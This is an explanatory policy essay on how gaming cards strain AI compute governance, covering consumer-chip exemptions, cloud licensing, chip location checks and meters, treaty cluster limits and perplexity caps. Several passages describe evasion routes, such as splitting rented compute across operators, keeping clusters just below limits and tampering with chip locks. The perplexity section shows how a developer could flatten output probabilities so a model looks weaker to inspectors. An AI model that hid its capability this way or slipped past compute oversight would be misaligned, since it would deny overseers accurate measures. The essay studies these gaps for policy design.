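Neither kind of existing rule handles gaming cards well. Chip thresholds unintentionally cover some of them, and officials cannot use training-compute thresholds to detect what the cards' owners do together. The main proposals for improvement differ in what officials would check: the chips in data centres, the compute that customers rent, the location of each chip, the size of each cluster, or the finished model.

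### Exempting consumer chips

The simplest proposal is to exempt consumer chips. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that manufacturers seal a second processor into a tamper-resistant case with each data-centre AI chip. This processor could let outsiders verify what the chip had been doing, or block uses that break agreed rules. The authors think governments could probably exempt gaming cards, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice a state or large company using them at scale, too few exist to matter, and nobody could recall the ones already sold. The exemption they propose depends on governments making reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness in big clusters and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them.

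Experience mostly supports the claim that people would notice consumer devices being bought or converted in bulk. An informant spotted the people buying 1,400 old PlayStations in Detroit, and rising prices and a leaked video drew attention to the Chinese workshops that convert RTX 5090s. But nobody has publicly identified the workshops' customers, and noticing achieves little unless a government can act. Aarne and Petrie assume an international agreement with inspectors. They also wrote in April 2025 that major companies were not exploiting the lower price of consumer cards, for legal and practical reasons. Huge Chinese orders for RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, which benefit from the same legal relief, have since weakened that point.

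Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. The arithmetic favours this idea:

chance of auditing at least one diverted card = 1 − (1 − share of sales audited)<sup>diverted cards</sup>

Auditors could check one sale in 1,000 and leave the other 999 customers alone. A buyer who had diverted 18,400 RTX 5090s, enough for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, would have about one chance in 100 million of escaping every audit. A buyer with 100 cards would escape nine times out of ten. The auditors would still have to recognise false paperwork, and an honest first buyer may have resold the card.

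Whether the stock of cards is too small depends on what a government wants to prevent. Matching the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 920,000 RTX 5090s at 30% utilisation and cost $7.8 billion at October's prices. On the same assumptions, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take only 1,840 cards and cost $16 million. Aarne and Petrie focus on the larger runs. They argue that rules need to cover only the moving frontier, because developers with the most compute will stay ahead and can use their models to build defences. The stock is probably too small to undermine such rules, but it is easily large enough to break a fixed ceiling set well below the frontier.

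Aarne and Petrie argue that limits on new consumer chips would hardly hamper malicious users, who could keep using old ones. That is right for now, but it will become less true with time after a restriction begins. Suppose that graphics cards last eight years, sales stay level and performance keeps doubling every 4.3 years. Cards sold before the restriction would then supply about a third of the total performance in people's homes after four years, and none after eight.

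Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could fine-tune and run models on gaming cards, but argue that these users would rarely get the weights of powerful models because the guarantees would protect those weights. This is the weakest part of their case, since developers publish the weights of models that fit on one card and are perhaps a year behind the frontier. Exempting the cards does not cause this problem, but the guarantees cannot solve it.

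The condition about clusters is important because if the exemption depends on how a company markets a chip, manufacturers will design AI products to qualify, as Nvidia has done with the RTX PRO 5500. A test based on memory and on links between chips would be harder to get round, because large training runs need both. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a small tax on general-purpose capability or fast networking, to encourage manufacturers to restrict most consumer chips as much as those in games consoles. Gamers would lose little, but students and small laboratories that use gaming cards for research would lose more.

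### Licensing remote use

For years, US export rules did not cover rented computing. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies built businesses on this exclusion. Megaspeed International, for example, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia, then sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*.

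Under the rule of November 2026, chips for such a data centre need a licence if the centre will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H200s, to companies from China or the other restricted countries. The rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Existing suppliers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, because it believes they do not pose the same threat.

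Small users benefit from the size limit. A Chinese start-up that rents 100 H200s uses 13% of it. A person with one RTX 5090 at home uses 0.06% and is not running a data centre anyway. The rule also covers RTX 5090s, so about 1,790 of them in one data centre would reach the limit.

The RTX 5090D and RTX PRO 5500 apparently do not count toward the limit. Morrison Foerster lists the same categories as the existing chip rules, so the exemption for slower products not made for data centres still applies. An operator in Malaysia could therefore fill a building with these cards for a Chinese customer without approaching the limit.

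The separate requirement for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries depends on the destination, and BIS's summary gives no minimum quantity. So a wholesaler in São Paulo that imports RTX 5090s for gamers could need a licence for each shipment, unless an exception for products not made for data centres applies. The exclusion for companies with American headquarters helps large cloud providers much more than local computer shops.

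Customers can try to evade the limit by dividing their work among operators. The rule counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated companies and connect them with its own software. The licence requirement depends on what the parties know, and no single operator would see the whole project.

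Cloud companies, however, already log the type of chip, the hours used and the network traffic, so Ansari rates the monitoring of billing data as possible today. Software can also recognise AI training from signals such as power and memory use, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. Nobody has systematically tested this method against customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when they divide training among providers. Egan and Heim have proposed that providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. That would protect privacy, but a customer who uses ten providers would escape detection unless the providers shared their counts.

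Enforcement also depends on BIS, a Commerce Department agency that may not have wanted the rule. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had resisted publication "to the bitter end". McGuire was inferring this, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also accused Commerce of standing in the way. Congress may put similar limits into law. The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026).

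### Checks inside the chip

Most smuggling would be easier to detect if chips could report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods in the current draft as facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip.

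In the signal method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A home connection can easily add 20 milliseconds, which raises the maximum distance to 3,000 kilometres and puts Guangzhou within range. A chip that replies too slowly fails the check, but this does not prove that it has moved.

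As introduced in 2025, the bill covered products in the same export categories as BIS's chip rules. It would apply to an exported RTX 5090 but not to the slower RTX 5090D, and it would not directly apply to a card sold and kept in the United States. Manufacturers might still fit the feature to every card to avoid making two versions. Congress could narrow the definition of covered products before a final vote.

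The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia also uses the Blackwell design in the RTX 5090 and its workstation cards, so the effect on those cards will depend on how the final text defines the class.

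The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, replied in November that Nvidia's own staff had told him tracking was feasible. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the evidence is one supporter's account of private talks. His claim is plausible for data-centre chips, which are always on, have fast connections and belong to known companies.

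Gaming cards are a much worse fit. If 200 of the 20,000 chips in a data centre stop replying, an inspector can go and look for them. If a million people each own an RTX 5090 and 2% of the cards don't reply for a month, 20,000 cards are missing. That is slightly more than a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run needs, but nearly all of them would be missing for innocent reasons, such as their owners being on holiday, having sold them or keeping them offline. The system would also record when people used their computers and roughly where they lived.

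Designers have proposed meters that count a chip's operations, because location checks do not show what the chip is doing. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small blocks on the chip each track a usage allowance that falls with every authorised calculation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Another design puts a single guarantee processor in a sealed case, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option adapts the performance counters already in H100s, but engineers built those for debugging, and firmware can access them.

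Ansari classifies metering as still needing research and development. Aarne and colleagues estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work began now, they would therefore be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. Ansari also found that, among 20 hardware mechanisms, the ones an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

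Officials would learn little from a meter on a single gaming card. An RTX 5090 running at full training speed all year performs 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so it would take about 150 years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A contributor to a huge training run would look much like a keen gamer unless officials added up the readings from many cards, which would require a register of the cards' owners.

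Tampering is the other difficulty. Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals on nuclear material. This is a sensible standard for a data centre that inspectors visit, but nobody would check for those traces in a home. Software locks can also fail quickly, as Nvidia's mining limiter did on some cards.

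### Counting clusters under a treaty

Several researchers want an international agreement to track AI chips or limit their use. Ansari lists Belfield's plan for a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" by Ramiah and colleagues, which would combine chip registers with hardware caps on FLOP. Aarne and Petrie propose random inspections of registered chips, data centres and chip factories. They would set a low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because a few multinational companies hold most of them and a register would cost little to run.

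The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, goes much further. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Chips count as a cluster if they are in one place or connected to work together. Private owners could keep smaller clusters.

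Sixteen H100s have a total TPP of about 253,000, barely 2% of the November rule's limit. If a treaty counted gaming hardware by TPP, these numbers would reach each limit:

| Device | TPP each | To match 16 H100s | To reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 16 | 759 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 38 | 1,790 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 48 | 2,271 |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 54 | 2,527, if the rule counted it |
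| PlayStation 5 Pro | About 2,400 | 106 | 5,000, if the rule counted it |

Matching the H100s' actual training speed would take 76 RTX 5090s. By either measure, a large gaming café or a university computer room could cross the threshold without anyone training an AI model there. A treaty could exempt such places, but its definition of an AI chip would then have to serve the purpose that Aarne and Petrie assign to the consumer exemption.

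The limit is this low so that a cluster that escaped monitoring could not break the training ban quickly by itself. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The risk is that someone combines clusters. The 1,840 RTX 5090s needed to do it in 100 days would fit into 50 sites of 37 cards each, with every site just below the limit. That calculation ignores the time lost to slow connections between sites, which would make the project harder but perhaps not impossible.

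These sites would be hard to detect from their electricity use. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s draw only 21 kilowatts, about as much as three home chargers for electric cars.

Inspecting homes would be intrusive and ineffective. Suppose a million addresses have a top gaming card and 50 of them hide part of the project. Inspectors who visited 10,000 addresses at random would have a 39% chance of finding any of them. Nearly all the visits would be to people who had done nothing wrong, and many countries would require a warrant for each. Registering every card would reduce the guesswork, but officials would then have to track gifts, thefts and second-hand sales, and keep secure a list of homes containing equipment worth thousands of dollars.

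Supporters of a strict treaty can reply that governments wouldn't need to search homes. Governments could require sellers to report large purchases, audit a sample of smaller ones and use intelligence work to find organised groups. Aarne and Petrie expect agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, since a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips. Surveillance of researchers would also intrude on privacy, but it would affect far fewer people than home searches.

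Better training methods pose a more lasting problem. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, nine RTX 5090s could do in 2029 what takes 1,840 today. MIRI's draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient AI. Otherwise, the limit would have to fall far enough to cover single home computers. But enforcing these restrictions would mean policing publications and experiments, which are harder to count than chips. Aarne and Petrie avoid this by regulating only the frontier, but MIRI would not accept continued advances there.

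### Measuring the model by perplexity

Officials could also limit what a model can do, regardless of the hardware that produced it. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

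Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows it a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

If the probabilities for three tokens are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

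Unlike a training-compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not have to be lowered each year as methods improve, because a model that reaches the same perplexity with a tenth of the FLOP still reaches the limit. Developers already track nearly the same quantity during training, so they could stop before crossing it. The limit also leaves home users alone, because the duty falls on whoever trained the model. Outsiders could check the developer's figure for openly published models. At 30% utilisation, an RTX 5090 would need about 17 minutes to test a 32-billion-parameter model on a million tokens.

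Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity could miss much of the progress from the training it encouraged.

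The measure would be easy to game because a developer trying to stay within a limit wants its model to look weak. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 80%. The developer could flatten the probabilities to give that token only 50%, which raises its perplexity from 1.25 to 2. The token is still the model's first choice, so the model's answers need not change. Inspectors with access to the weights could reverse this trick, but probably not every subtler one.

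Perplexity might still work as one of several measures, alongside tests of dangerous abilities. But inspectors can test only the models they know about. To find an undeclared training run, they would need records of chip sales or cloud use, or informants.
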